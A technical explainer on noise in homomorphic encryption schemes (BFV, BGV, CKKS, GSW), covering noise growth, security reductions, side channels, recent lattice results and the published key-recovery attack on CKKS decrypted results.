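BFV has the same cross terms, but they are a small part of its noise. The product of two raw decryptions contains D², so the scheme has to multiply by t/q to get back to D. This shrinks e₁e₂ to almost nothing, but it also scales down multiples of q that would otherwise have disappeared modulo q. Before reduction modulo q, each raw decryption is D·m + e + q·w, where the wraparound w depends on the ciphertext and the secret key. The noise of the product therefore also contains t(e₁w₂ + e₂w₁) and −(m₁w₂ + m₂w₁). In Gao and Yates's bounds, t(e₁w₂ + e₂w₁) can be 2n times as large as m₁e₂ + m₂e₁, where n is the number of coefficients in a polynomial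 and the secret key has coefficients −1, 0 and 1. For n = 8,192, that is a factor of about 16,000.

In all three schemes, the messages and noises are polynomials. If these have only two coefficients and x² is replaced by −1, the product of a message m = u + vx and a noise e = f + gx is (uf − vg) + (ug + vf)x. Both coefficients of the message affect both coefficients of the product. Likewise, when the polynomials have thousands of coefficients, changing one coefficient of a message can change every coefficient of the noise.

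A product also has three components instead of two, and decrypting it requires the square of the secret key as well as the key itself. Relinearisation uses the evaluation key to reduce the product to two components. This adds noise that depends on the ciphertext, the secret key and the errors in the evaluation key. Biasioli, Marcolla and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate BGV Parameters Selection*, find this noise negligible in BGV compared with the noise from multiplication and modulus switching.

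### One message disappears from the formula in GSW

A GSW ciphertext is a matrix C that satisfies

s·C = b·(s·G) + η,

where b is the bit, η is a list of small errors and G is a fixed public matrix. The multiplication uses an operation written G⁻¹, which splits every entry of a matrix into binary digits. Multiplying by G puts the digits back together. The product of two ciphertexts is C₁·G⁻¹(C₂), and multiplying it by the key gives

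s·C₁·G⁻¹(C₂) = b₁·(s·C₂) + η₁·G⁻¹(C₂) = b₁b₂·(s·G) + b₁·η₂ + η₁·G⁻¹(C₂).

The noise is b₁·η₂ + η₁·G⁻¹(C₂). It includes the right ciphertext's noise η₂ only if the left bit b₁ is 1. The right bit does not multiply any noise.

The left noise grows much faster than the right because it is multiplied by a matrix of binary digits that may have thousands of rows, so the order of multiplication matters. Suppose we multiply eight ciphertexts with noise 1, and G⁻¹ can increase the left noise a thousandfold. Halevi compares three ways to order the multiplications. If each fresh ciphertext goes on the left and the accumulated product on the right, the final noise is at most 7,001. Multiplying the ciphertexts in pairs, then multiplying the results in pairs until one remains, gives a bound of about 10⁹. Keeping the accumulated product on the left gives a bound of about 10²¹.

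In the first arrangement, the noise depends on where the first 0 appears. A 0 in third place removes the noise of all five ciphertexts to its right, while a 0 in seventh place removes only the noise of the last ciphertext. The product decrypts to 0 in both cases, but the noise is typically larger in the second, and the key holder could notice the difference.

### Rounding and the secret key

Modulus switching reduces noise by converting a ciphertext to a smaller modulus. The server multiplies every number in the ciphertext by the ratio of the new modulus to the old one and rounds each result to a whole number. The multiplication shrinks the existing noise, but the rounding adds new noise.

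We can switch the toy ciphertext ((20, 31), 6) from modulus 97 to modulus 49. Multiplying by 49/97 gives about ((10.10, 15.66), 3.03), which rounds to ((10, 16), 3). With the key (5, 11), the new raw decryption is 3 − 226 = −223, or 22 modulo 49. This is close to 24, the new encoding of 1, so the ciphertext still decrypts to 1. Without rounding, the old raw decryption, 50, would have scaled to about 25.26. Most of the difference comes from rounding 15.66 up by 0.34, because decryption multiplies that error by 11, the second entry of the key.

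The server knows the ciphertext before and after rounding, so it can calculate every rounding error, but not the resulting noise, because it doesn't know the 5 and the 11. Halevi's bound on this noise is half the sum of the absolute values of the key's entries, so schemes that use modulus switching choose keys with small entries.

If the old noise shrinks enough, the rounding noise is nearly all that remains. To ensure this in BGV, Biasioli and colleagues choose moduli so that the old noise contributes less than a hundredth as much variance as the rounding. Much of the noise's earlier dependence on the messages then disappears, until the next multiplication adds new cross terms. CKKS divides by Δ in almost the same way, but this shrinks the message along with the noise, so the lost precision does not come back.

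### What bootstrapping resets

Halevi stresses that bootstrapping computes only on a fresh encryption of the secret key. The old ciphertext just determines which function to evaluate, so its noise does not carry over into the result. In the toy scheme, where rounding works for noise up to about 24, ciphertexts with noise 5 and 20 would both come out with about the same amount of noise.

Bootstrapping cannot correct a message that is already wrong. If the noise had reached 30, bootstrapping would produce a clean-looking encryption of the wrong bit, and the new noise would not reveal the mistake.

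The noise after bootstrapping comes from the errors in the encrypted key and from the operations that make up decryption, so in GSW the bits that multiply noise can now be bits of the secret key. The noise also depends on the old ciphertext, which determines the operations. Bootstrapping in this form uses no new randomness, so repeating it on the same ciphertext gives the same result with the same noise. Halevi notes that a scheme built this way may still lack circuit privacy.

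CKKS decryption does not round the noise away, so bootstrapping does not remove it either. The contributor to the OpenFHE discussion says that bootstrapping instead "recharges your compute budget", which allows further multiplications while the precision continues to fall.

### Worst-case and average-case estimates

Designers have to choose the modulus before anyone encrypts anything, so they need to predict how large the noise will become. A worst-case estimate gives a bound that the noise cannot exceed. For an average-case estimate, designers treat the noise as random, track its variance through the computation, and derive a bound that the noise will exceed only with very small probability.

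The worst-case noise can be far larger than the typical noise. Suppose n = 8,192 and each coefficient of the key is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. When a BFV or CKKS ciphertext changes modulus, the rounding can add noise of up to about 4,097 to a coefficient, but the standard deviation of that noise is only about 21. Reaching the maximum would require thousands of rounding errors to be as large as possible and their contributions to all have the same sign.

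Gao and Yates use strict worst-case bounds, which rule out decryption failures. For BFV, they show that a multiplication raises the noise bound by a factor of at most 3.5tn², or about 44 bits when n = 8,192 and t = 65,537. Other estimates described as worst-case are less strict. Murphy and Player (2024) point out in *A Central Limit Approach for Ring-LWE Noise Analysis* that many rely on heuristics, such as assuming that a Gaussian variable stays within six or ten standard deviations of its mean.

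Average-case estimates allow smaller moduli, which make computation faster, but they usually assume that the noises are independent and can be badly wrong when inputs are related. The sum of 10,000 independent noises with standard deviation σ has a standard deviation of 100σ, because positive and negative errors largely cancel. If a program instead adds 10,000 copies of one ciphertext, nothing cancels and the standard deviation is 10,000σ. A designer who expected independent inputs might allow for noise up to 1,000σ, ten standard deviations, and consider failure practically impossible. The noise in the sum of copies would exceed that limit about 92 percent of the time. Attackers who see decrypted results can exploit such mistakes.

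Even when messages are encrypted separately, the noises in their ciphertexts are not fully independent. In BGV, the noise of a fresh ciphertext includes e·u + e₁·s + e₀. The encryption algorithm draws u, e₀ and e₁ anew each time, but s is the secret key and e is an error in the public key, so both are the same in every ciphertext. Multiplying two ciphertexts therefore produces terms with s² and e².

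Biasioli and colleagues calculate the size of this effect. Multiplying two independent random polynomials, whose coefficients have variance V, gives coefficients with variance nV². When a polynomial s is multiplied by itself, most products appear twice because sᵢsⱼ and sⱼsᵢ are equal, which doubles the variance to about 2nV². The correction is larger for higher powers, reaching a factor of 6 when two terms that each contain s² are multiplied.

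In their tests with OpenFHE, this correction made the predictions very accurate. For n = 8,192, they predicted a variance of 2^95.68 after one multiplication and measured 2^95.65. Without the factor of 2, the prediction would have been 2^94.68. Murphy and Player had assumed independence and sometimes underestimated the noise in the HElib and SEAL libraries. They suspect that this assumption was partly responsible, since later work found that it fails for BFV.

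Even a correct variance does not determine how often extreme values occur. Gao and Zheng (2025), in *A Critique on Average-Case Noise Analysis in RLWE-Based Homomorphic Encryption*, calculate that multiplication produces heavy-tailed noise, which takes extreme values more often than a Gaussian with the same variance. Failure probabilities based on a Gaussian may therefore be much too low. For example, when Biasioli and colleagues left out modulus switching and chose a modulus that should have given a failure probability of about 2⁻⁸³, about 3 percent of decryptions failed.

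They argue that BGV remains safe in normal use because programs switch the modulus before each multiplication. The rounding noise is a sum of thousands of small contributions, so it is close to Gaussian, and in their samples the noise after the next multiplication also looked Gaussian. This is good evidence about typical noise, but 50,000 samples cannot directly test a probability of 2⁻⁸³. For three successive multiplications with n = 8,192, their method needs a modulus of about 125 bits, compared with the 152 bits OpenFHE chooses.

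In slides for the FHE.org 2026 meeting, Biasioli, Marcolla and colleagues (2026) conclude that average-case analysis still makes sense, at least for BGV. For CKKS, a reply in another OpenFHE forum discussion, *How to compute the decryption error probability in CKKS*, calls estimating failure probabilities an active area of research and says that nobody has yet built a complete noise estimator for functional bootstrapping, which applies a function to the message while refreshing the ciphertext.

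### Measuring the noise in a given ciphertext

Anyone can calculate these estimates, because they depend only on public parameters and the planned computation. They describe how large the noise is likely to be or could be, but not its value in a particular ciphertext. For example, Biasioli and colleagues assume random messages, so their formulas give the same variance whatever a client encrypts.

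Finding a ciphertext's noise requires the secret key, because it involves calculating a·s, as in the toy scheme. Murphy and Player therefore distinguish estimates that anyone can make in advance from measurements of a given ciphertext, which use the secret key while the program runs.

The only other way to get the exact noise is from someone who has used the key. CKKS leaves the noise in its decrypted results, so anyone who sees a result and knows the exact answer can subtract that answer from the result to find the noise.

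Finding the noise in a ciphertext requires the key. The product 28,161,210 has a noise of 38 if the key is 1,001. If the key were 1,003, the remainder would be −21 and the noise −11. The product alone doesn't show which key is right.

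## Why can an observer without the key not use that noise?

Measuring the noise in a ciphertext exactly requires the secret key, but an observer might be able to read messages using only a test that guesses correctly, slightly more often than chance, whether the noise is odd or even. If the encryption is semantically secure, no efficient test of this kind can work without the key. Anyone can turn fresh ciphertexts into evaluated ones, so a test that extracted messages from evaluated noise would also break fresh ciphertexts, whose noise is independent of the message.

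### From evaluated ciphertexts back to fresh ones

Halevi defines semantic security without mentioning evaluation, because evaluation is "a public algorithm with no secrets". In the definition, the attacker receives the public key and an encryption of 0 or 1, and has to guess which bit was encrypted. The attacker can evaluate functions on the ciphertext before guessing.

In the integer scheme, where a ciphertext of the bit b has the form pq + 2r + b with noise r, a single multiplication can put the whole message into the noise. If p = 1,001, q = 7 and r = 3, then 7,013 encrypts 0 and 7,014 encrypts 1. The number 10 is a valid encryption of 0, with q = 0 and r = 5, so anyone can multiply a ciphertext by it. The products are 70,130 and 70,140, which leave remainders of 60 and 70 modulo 1,001, so their noises are 30 and 35. In general, the product has noise 10r + 5b, which is odd exactly when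 b is 1.

If someone could tell, without knowing p, whether the noise in such a product is odd, they could break any fresh ciphertext. They would multiply it by 10, apply the test to the product and read the bit b, even though the fresh ciphertext's own noise, r, carries no information about b.

The same reasoning works for every homomorphic scheme and every efficiently computable function f. Let T be an efficient test that looks at the public keys, the input ciphertexts and everything the server computes from them, and tells the inputs x and y apart with advantage δ. An attacker on fresh ciphertexts can use T as follows:

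1. Receive the public keys and a fresh encryption of either x or y.
2. Evaluate f on that ciphertext, keeping every intermediate result.
3. Run T on all of this and give its answer.

T receives exactly what it would receive on a real server, so the attacker also has advantage δ. If no efficient attacker has an advantage above ε against fresh ciphertexts, δ cannot exceed ε.

The argument requires no assumption about how the noise behaves. It holds however strongly the noise depends on the message, even if someone chose f to maximize that dependence. It also holds for approximate schemes. Li and Micciancio recover CKKS keys from decrypted results, but they point out that their attack does not contradict the original security claim for CKKS, semantic security under the RLWE assumption. Their version of the definition also gives the attacker the evaluation key before the attacker chooses the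 two messages.

An observer who sees only part of the server's memory, or does not know f, can do no better than T. A dishonest server gains nothing by running a different program, because the attacker in step 2 could run that program too. Altered ciphertexts become dangerous when somebody decrypts them. Li and Micciancio note that no homomorphic scheme can withstand an attacker who may freely choose ciphertexts for decryption. Such an attacker could add an encryption of 0 to the target ciphertext, submit the new ciphertext and receive the target's message.

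### Many inputs

Halevi's definition covers a single encrypted bit, but a server may hold billions. Cryptographers extend the guarantee to all of them with a hybrid argument, which changes one input at a time.

Let the two possible inputs be x = (x₁, …, x_N) and y = (y₁, …, y_N), with each bit encrypted separately. For each i from 0 to N, let Hᵢ be a list of ciphertexts that encrypt the first i bits of y followed by the last N − i bits of x. Then H₀ encrypts x and H_N encrypts y. For example, if x = 01 and y = 10, then H₀, H₁ and H₂ encrypt 01, 11 and 10, respectively.

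Write Pᵢ for the probability that T answers 1 when the server starts from Hᵢ. The advantage of T is the difference between P₀ and P_N, and

|P₀ − P_N| ≤ |P₀ − P₁| + |P₁ − P₂| + … + |P_{N−1} − P_N| ≤ N·ε.

Each difference is at most ε because two neighbouring lists differ in only one ciphertext. An attacker who receives an encryption of either xᵢ or yᵢ can encrypt the other N − 1 bits with the public key, evaluate f on the complete list and run T. If T could distinguish the neighbouring lists with an advantage above ε, the attacker would break the encryption of that single bit.

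With 2³⁰ encrypted inputs, about a billion, and an ε of 2⁻¹²⁸, the total advantage is at most 2⁻⁹⁸.

This sum has one term for each input and none for the gates, the elementary operations of the computation. The attacker can compute every gate from the fresh ciphertexts without knowing which of the two lists it has, so the gates add nothing to the bound, even though every multiplication adds noise that depends on the messages. The bound is therefore N·ε whether the computation has ten gates or 2⁴⁰.

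Evaluating the gates does take the attacker time, and ε depends on how much time the attacker has. Cryptographers often take 128 bits of security to mean that an attacker who performs t operations has an advantage of at most t/2¹²⁸. If repeating the evaluation and running T take 2⁶⁰ operations in all, ε is 2⁻⁶⁸, and the bound for 2³⁰ inputs becomes 2⁻³⁸, or about one in 275 billion.

These bounds are often pessimistic. In Regev's public-key scheme, replacing the public key with uniformly random numbers adds only one ε to the bound, however many ciphertexts there are, and the designer can make the remaining statistical distance as small as desired. Halevi's definition for secret-key schemes needs no sum, because the attacker receives a whole sequence of ciphertexts at once. The two possible sequences of messages must have the same length, since encryption does not hide how many ciphertexts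 a client sends.

### Power, timing and radiation

A running computer also draws power, takes time, gets warm and emits radio waves, in ways that depend on the numbers it handles. For instance, a processor may use slightly more power when more of the bits in a register change. In a homomorphic computation, the numbers include ciphertexts whose noise depends on the messages.

The reduction extends to such traces if an efficient algorithm can simulate them. The simulator may use the ciphertexts, the public keys, the program and a description of the machine, but no secrets. Suppose that no efficient test can tell its simulated traces from real ones with an advantage above δ. We can get from the real traces for x to the real traces for y in three steps:

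- Replacing the real traces for x with simulated ones changes the test's behaviour by at most δ.
- Changing the inputs from x to y changes it by at most N·ε, because the simulation is now just more public computation.
- Replacing the simulated traces for y with real ones adds at most another δ.

The observer's total advantage is at most N·ε + 2δ. If the simulation is good, an observer who also has an antenna and a power meter learns almost nothing more about the messages than one who has only the ciphertexts.

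The argument requires only that a simulator exists, so we do not have to build one. A simulator plausibly exists for an ordinary processor, since the processor's behaviour follows from its circuits, its temperature and the data it receives. An attacker could also buy an identical machine, feed it the same ciphertexts and record the traces. If an accurate simulation required a quantum computer, the argument would have to assume that LWE is hard for quantum computers too.

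Software that handles secret keys should take the same time whatever the key is, because attackers can learn a great deal from small differences in timing. Evaluation software does not need this precaution to protect the client's data. If a modular reduction takes longer for some ciphertexts than for others, the timing reveals something about numbers that the server already has. However, a company that computes with unencrypted model weights may leak them to anyone who can time its computations.

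### Objections

The noise contains information about the message, and an observer with unlimited computing power could extract it, but the same observer could decrypt the fresh ciphertexts directly. The information in the noise is no easier to reach than the information in the rest of the ciphertext.

In Halevi's example of encrypted file storage, the client's request can consist of encrypted selector bits, with a 1 for the file it wants and a 0 for every other file. The server multiplies each file by its selector and adds the results. In GSW, if the selector is the left factor, the noise of each product includes the file's noise only when the selector is 1. The returned ciphertext therefore contains the noise of the chosen file, which is also in the ciphertext the server has stored. A test that recognised this shared noise would reveal which file was chosen, but it would also tell an encrypted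 1 from an encrypted 0, so the server could have used it on the selectors as soon as they arrived.

A program inside a cryptographic box might also shape its noise on purpose. In GSW, the noise of a long product depends on where the first 0 appears, so a program could send a signal by choosing values that make some noises large and others small. To run a hidden program, the operators evaluate a fixed circuit that takes the encrypted program as input. A program that sends signals and one that sits idle are then two messages of equal length, so the reduction applies to them as to any other pair. An accomplice outside the box who knows the signaling code gains no advantage, because we can include that code in T. Someone with the secret key could read the signal.

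Christiano's argument about heat and radio waves also covers hardware faults. If the machine can be simulated efficiently, an encrypted program cannot choose when to crash it. Otherwise, anyone could tell two encrypted programs apart by waiting for a crash.

Decryption failures can depend on the messages, but their consequences appear only after someone has used the key. The server cannot tell an evaluated ciphertext with too much noise from one that will decrypt correctly. If the client complains about a wrong answer or sends the same job again, the server learns one bit that it could not have computed from the ciphertexts, and the reduction no longer applies.

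Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, give an example of how much such a bit can matter. They used AI agents to look for flaws in published cryptographic constructions. In one encryption scheme, they found that whether decryption accepts or rejects a ciphertext reveals whether the decryption noise is above or below a threshold.

An observer could also collect ciphertexts and traces for years. A server that receives a million encrypted inputs a day receives about 2³³ in thirty years. With an ε of 2⁻¹²⁸, the bound is still about 2⁻⁹⁵, provided that this ε holds for an attacker with enough time to repeat thirty years of work. Averaging many traces of one computation removes random measurement error, which is how attackers extract keys from machines that contain them. On a machine that only evaluates, averaging gives a more accurate measurement of how the hardware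 responds to ciphertexts that the observer could already copy from memory.

An observer can store ciphertexts, and a better algorithm for LWE would expose the old ones along with the new. A medical record may need to stay private for decades, so the client has to trust that LWE will stay hard for that long.

### What the machine must not do

The reduction compares two runs of the same public computation, both starting from ciphertexts made elsewhere. A real system can differ from this setup in several ways.

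The argument fails most obviously when the machine that evaluates the ciphertexts also holds the secret key. Its traces may then depend on the key, in which case no simulator could produce them from public data. Keeping the key in a separate program or a protected area of memory does not restore the argument if the key operations and the evaluation share a processor or a power supply, because the observer can measure both together.

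The client also has to encrypt its data before sending it to the server, because whoever encrypts a message sees both the message and the random choices that hide it. Anyone who learns all the random choices behind a ciphertext can subtract their contribution and read the message. The server can still safely encrypt constants that everyone knows.

Published side-channel attacks on homomorphic encryption software illustrate both problems. In *RevEAL*, Aydin, Karabulut and colleagues (2022) measured a processor's power use while it encrypted a message with an old version of SEAL. They targeted the step that draws the random noise, and a single measurement gave them enough of the noise to recover the message. In *Leaking Secrets in Homomorphic Encryption with Side-Channel Attacks*, Aydin and Aysu (2024) measured power use during key generation in SEAL and recovered the secret key, also from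 a single measurement. These attacks show that a client needs to protect the device on which it creates keys and encrypts data. Neither attack measured evaluation, so neither is evidence that a server without the key can read messages from its own power use.

The sequence of operations must also be independent of the data. Homomorphic evaluation largely enforces this, because the server cannot see whether an encrypted condition is true. It has to compute both branches of an if-statement and select the right result under encryption, and it has to run each loop for a number of rounds fixed in advance. But the client's choices can still reveal data. If a hospital requests a diabetes model only for patients with high blood sugar, each request reveals that the patient's blood sugar is high. Similarly, a client that stops a long computation after decrypting a satisfactory intermediate result reveals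 information about that result.

### Publishing an encryption of the key

The reduction also works when the attacker holds the evaluation key, which includes an encryption of the secret key, as long as fresh ciphertexts remain secure when the evaluation key is public. Ordinary semantic security does not guarantee this, because it covers only messages that an attacker could choose, and an attacker who doesn't know the secret key cannot choose it as a message.

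An artificial example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a secure scheme's encryption algorithm is modified so that it first checks whether the message is the secret key for the public key, for instance by using it to decrypt a few test ciphertexts. If it is, the algorithm outputs it unencrypted. The scheme remains semantically secure, because anyone who could trigger this rule would already have the key. But publishing an "encryption" of the secret key would let anyone read the key and decrypt every ciphertext made with the public key.

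LWE encryption can safely encrypt at least simple functions of its own key. In the toy scheme modulo 97 with the key (5, 11), the ciphertext ((3, 7), 95) encrypts 0 with noise 3. Subtracting 1 from the first entry gives ((2, 7), 95). Its raw decryption is 95 − 87 = 8, which is the first entry of the key, 5, plus the old noise, 3. Anyone can therefore turn an encryption of 0 into a noisy encryption of a key entry without knowing that entry, so publishing such a ciphertext does not help an attacker.

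This trick produces only linear functions of the key, such as one entry or the sum of two. Relinearisation needs an encryption of the key's square, and bootstrapping keys can also contain products of key entries. Schemes assume circular security for these cases.

Designers can avoid the assumption by using a chain of keys. They encrypt the first secret key under the second, the second under the third, and so on, and the computation moves along the chain. Since the last secret key is not encrypted under anything, a proof can replace the encryption of the key before it with an encryption of 0, then do the same for each earlier key in turn. This argument does not work when a key is encrypted under itself, because there is no last key to start from. But a chain requires designers to fix the depth of the computation in advance, and the evaluation key grows with that depth.

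### LWE at the end of 2026

The argument depends on the hardness of LWE or RLWE, which nobody has proved. The most serious scare for LWE itself came in April 2024, when *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* (Chen, 2024) presented a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for LWE with certain ratios of modulus to noise. Eight days later Chen withdrew the claim, because Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick had independently found an error in the ninth step that Chen could not repair. A correct algorithm of this kind might well have threatened homomorphic encryption before ordinary lattice encryption, because schemes such as BFV and CKKS need a modulus that is very large compared with the fresh noise, and LWE becomes easier as that ratio grows.

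AI systems produced several new results on lattices and related problems in 2026. In July, Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described an attack on HAWK, a proposed lattice-based signature scheme. The attack reduces the expected work of finding a key for HAWK-256, a small version of the scheme, from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸. HAWK relies on a different problem, lattice isomorphism, and the attack exploits a symmetry in its particular lattice. Anthropic says the result does not affect lattice cryptography in general.

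In October OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held conjecture that certain logical satisfiability problems take exponential time to solve. In *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, Smart (2026) used ChatGPT to derive an attack on RLWE from this result. The attack runs on ordinary computers and takes subexponential time when the secret consists of 0s and 1s and the errors are sufficiently small. The paper also extends the method to other secrets and to LWE without ring structure.

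The attack has no practical use, because the algorithm behind it improves on brute force only for inputs too large for any computer to store. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the faster of the algorithm's two versions is an exhaustive search whenever the input has fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses.

The quantum algorithm that Anthropic announced in November deserves more attention from users of homomorphic encryption. CIRG gives its running time as n^(poly(k)·log n), apart from polynomial factors, where n is the degree of the polynomials and k is the rank, the number of polynomial components. For a fixed k, this is quasi-polynomial in n, but it grows quickly with k. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an update in which Aaronson writes that the effect on encryption may depend strongly on whether someone can improve the dependence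 on k.

The standardised schemes ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and raise k for more security, as CIRG points out. CKKS, BFV and BGV usually have one large polynomial component and raise its degree instead, to 32,768 or more, which is the change that helps the new algorithm most. TFHE's ordinary ciphertexts have no ring structure, but its bootstrapping keys normally do, and breaking those would also reveal the key that protects the ciphertexts.

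The algorithm currently needs too many operations to be practical. At n = 32,768, n^(log₂ n) equals 2²²⁵, and the constant hidden in the exponent multiplies the 225. A constant of one half would reduce this factor to about 2¹¹², a serious problem for a scheme meant to offer 128 bits of security. The present algorithm needs far more operations than that. CIRG estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest version of ML-KEM. It expects improvements in the near future but gives no estimate for homomorphic schemes.

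According to CIRG, some of Anthropic's other results strengthen the theoretical foundation of unstructured LWE, and Aaronson expects designers to fall back on it despite its larger keys. Switching to it would make homomorphic encryption much less efficient, because CKKS, BFV and BGV rely on the ring structure to process thousands of numbers in one ciphertext. CIRG also recommends hybrids, which combine schemes with different mathematical foundations. Hybrids work well for key exchange, but a homomorphic server would have to compute through both layers of encryption.

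So far, flawed constructions have been a more immediate danger than a failure of LWE. Olejnik and Naskrecki report breaks of eight published constructions, several based on lattices, and say that every failure lies "one level above the assumption it rests on". A homomorphic scheme can fail in the same way if its designers choose poor parameters or make a mistake in the proof, even if LWE is hard.

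On 5 December 2026, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the statement, the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards of the American standards institute NIST and are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers. As Ryan explains, the NIST standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA are based on Module-LWE, a close relative of RLWE, so the weaknesses probably do not concern LWE at the sizes those standards use. But the statement does not mention LWE or homomorphic encryption, and the companies are withholding their methods, so it gives no direct assurance about the much larger rings and moduli of homomorphic schemes.

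## What do approximate decryptions give away?

Anyone who sees full-precision CKKS results and the ciphertexts they came from can usually compute the secret key. Li and Micciancio demonstrated this in 2021 with an attack that uses little more than subtraction and linear algebra. The attacker sends the key holder nothing unusual, but does see the decryption algorithm's output, which nobody can compute from public data.

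### Why CKKS leaves the noise in

Cheon, Kim and colleagues introduced CKKS in *Homomorphic Encryption for Arithmetic of Approximate Numbers*. The scheme places the noise after the significant figures of the message and treats it as part of the approximation error.

A scheme could remove this noise by scaling up the message before encryption and rounding after decryption. Suppose the encoded message is 2,500, the noise is 3, and the noise never exceeds 5. The sender can multiply the message by 11 before encrypting. Decryption then gives 27,503, which rounds to 27,500, the nearest multiple of 11, and dividing by 11 recovers exactly 2,500. But noise grows during a computation, so the extra factor has to grow too, and Li and Micciancio note that it typically has to be exponential in the depth of the computation, or worse. CKKS doesn't use this extra factor, so it can run much deeper computations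 before it needs bootstrapping. Its users mostly work with measurements and statistics that are already inexact, so an error in the third decimal place seldom matters to them.

### From decrypted results to the key

An LWE ciphertext (a, b) satisfies b = a·s + m + e, where m is the encoded message. An approximate scheme decrypts it to d = b − a·s, which equals m + e. An observer who has both b and d can subtract one from the other:

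b − d = a·s (mod q).

The message and the noise both cancel, which leaves an exact linear equation in the key. The observer does not need to know the message, and the equation holds however large the noise is and whether or not it depends on the message.

In the toy scheme modulo 97, the ciphertext ((20, 31), 6) has the raw decryption 50. Subtracting gives 6 − 50 = −44, or 53 modulo 97, so

20s₁ + 31s₂ = 53.

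Suppose the key holder also decrypts an encryption of 0 with a = (7, 40) and e = −1. Its body b is 86 and its raw decryption is −1, which gives

7s₁ + 40s₂ = 87.

The determinant of the two equations is 20·40 − 31·7 = 583, which is 1 modulo 97, so no division is necessary. Then s₁ = 40·53 − 31·87 = −577, which is 5 modulo 97, and s₂ = 20·87 − 7·53 = 1,369, which is 11, so the key is (5, 11).

An exact scheme would have returned only the bits 1 and 0, and subtracting their encodings would have left the unknown noise in both equations.

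Recovering a key with n entries requires n independent equations. Random masks almost always provide them. In the toy scheme, two masks are enough about 99 percent of the time. Evaluated ciphertexts work as well as fresh ones, unless their equations follow from those the observer already has. For example, the sum of two ciphertexts that the key holder has already decrypted adds no independent equation.

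### One ciphertext can be enough

In CKKS, a, b and s are polynomials with N coefficients, so a single decrypted ciphertext gives N equations, which together form a·s = c. If a has an inverse, the observer can multiply c by that inverse to obtain s.

Suppose the polynomials have two coefficients, with x² replaced by −1 and arithmetic still modulo 97. Let the key be 5 + 11x and the mask 20 + 31x. Subtracting the decrypted polynomial from b leaves c = 50 + 84x, the product of the mask and the key. The inverse of the mask is 39 + 22x, because (20 + 31x)(39 + 22x) = 1 modulo 97. Multiplying c by this inverse recovers the whole key, 5 + 11x.

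When q is a large prime or a product of large primes, as in most libraries, nearly every random mask has an inverse. The original CKKS library, HEAAN, sets q to a power of two, so a mask has an inverse only if its coefficients add up to an odd number, which happens half the time. Otherwise, the observer learns part of the key and can recover the rest from more ciphertexts.

Real CKKS software returns a list of up to N/2 complex numbers, called slots, rather than the polynomial m + e itself. It computes the slots by evaluating the polynomial at certain points and dividing by the scaling factor. To recover the polynomial, the observer has to apply the inverse transformation, multiply by the scaling factor and round every coefficient to a whole number. Floating-point arithmetic introduces small errors in both conversions. If every coefficient is within one half of its true value before rounding,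 the rounding removes these errors and the attack works exactly as before.

### Experiments on four libraries

Li and Micciancio tested the attack on HEAAN, PALISADE, SEAL and HElib. They used polynomials with 2¹⁶ coefficients and a modulus of about 350 bits, which gives an estimated security well above 256 bits. In each run, they encrypted 2¹⁵ random numbers in the slots of one ciphertext, ran a computation on them, decrypted the result and tried to find the key. They did 100 runs for each setting and library.

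The computations were the variance of the 2¹⁵ numbers, the exponential function, and the logistic function, which turns a score into a probability in many machine-learning models. The last two used polynomial approximations of degree 5 or 10. A complete run took between a few seconds and a minute, mostly spent generating keys and computing on ciphertexts.

For the variance, the attack found the key in every run when the initial scaling factor was 2³⁰ or 2⁴⁰. With a factor of 2⁵⁰, it always succeeded for inputs of magnitude up to 32, but failed in some runs at 64 and above. For the other two functions, the attack on HEAAN, PALISADE and SEAL failed only in some runs of the exponential function, with the largest scaling factor and inputs of magnitude up to 8. The attack on HElib also failed in some runs at a factor of 2⁴⁰, because HElib often uses a larger scaling factor than the program specifies.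 Raising the degree of the polynomial made no significant difference.

The failures came from floating-point precision. A standard double-precision number holds 53 significant bits. When the decrypted polynomial was larger than about 2⁵², the last digits of its coefficients, which contain part of the noise, were lost in the conversion to slots and back. More accurate software was therefore easier to attack. PALISADE decodes with 64 bits of precision, which made the attack slightly more successful. A variant of HEAAN lost a few bits when it converted integers to floating-point numbers, and the attack failed more often. Replacing this conversion with a more careful one raised the success rate.

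Li and Micciancio regard even the settings with failures as insecure. They describe a second attack, based on lattice reduction, that runs in polynomial time and tolerates small errors in the recovered polynomial. They did not run it because the dimension is too large for existing lattice software. The proof also requires errors that shrink like 2^(−N/2) as N grows. For N = 2¹⁶ and a 350-bit modulus, the allowed error is far smaller than the errors of 1 to 80 that they measured in the failed variance runs. Their theorem therefore does not show that those settings are breakable, but failures that happen to result from floating-point arithmetic are not a reliable defense.

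The developers of all four libraries were told about the attack in October 2020, before it was published. They confirmed that it worked and responded by warning users or adding noise to decrypted results.

### A definition that includes decrypted results

The attack does not contradict the proof that CKKS is semantically secure, because the attacker in that definition never sees a decryption. The reduction for evaluated ciphertexts does not cover an observer who has m + e, because an attacker on fresh ciphertexts cannot produce that value without the key.

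With an exact scheme that never fails, an observer who knows the inputs and the function can already compute the decrypted result. HElib's *CKKS security*, a note for users of the library, explains that with an approximate scheme, even an attacker who knows what the result should be learns the error from the decryption.

Li and Micciancio proposed a stronger definition, IND-CPA-D, to cover this observer. It takes the form of a game. A referee generates the keys, secretly picks a bit, 0 or 1, and gives the attacker the public and evaluation keys. The attacker can then call three procedures, known as oracles, in any order:

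- The encryption oracle takes two messages, m₀ and m₁. It encrypts m₀ if the secret bit is 0 and m₁ if it is 1, and returns the ciphertext. The referee records both messages and the ciphertext.
- The evaluation oracle takes a function and a choice of recorded ciphertexts. It evaluates the function on them and returns the new ciphertext. The referee records this ciphertext, along with the two results that the function gives on the m₀ messages and on the m₁ messages.
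- The decryption oracle takes the number of a recorded ciphertext. If the two messages on record for it are equal, the oracle decrypts the ciphertext and returns the result. Otherwise it refuses.

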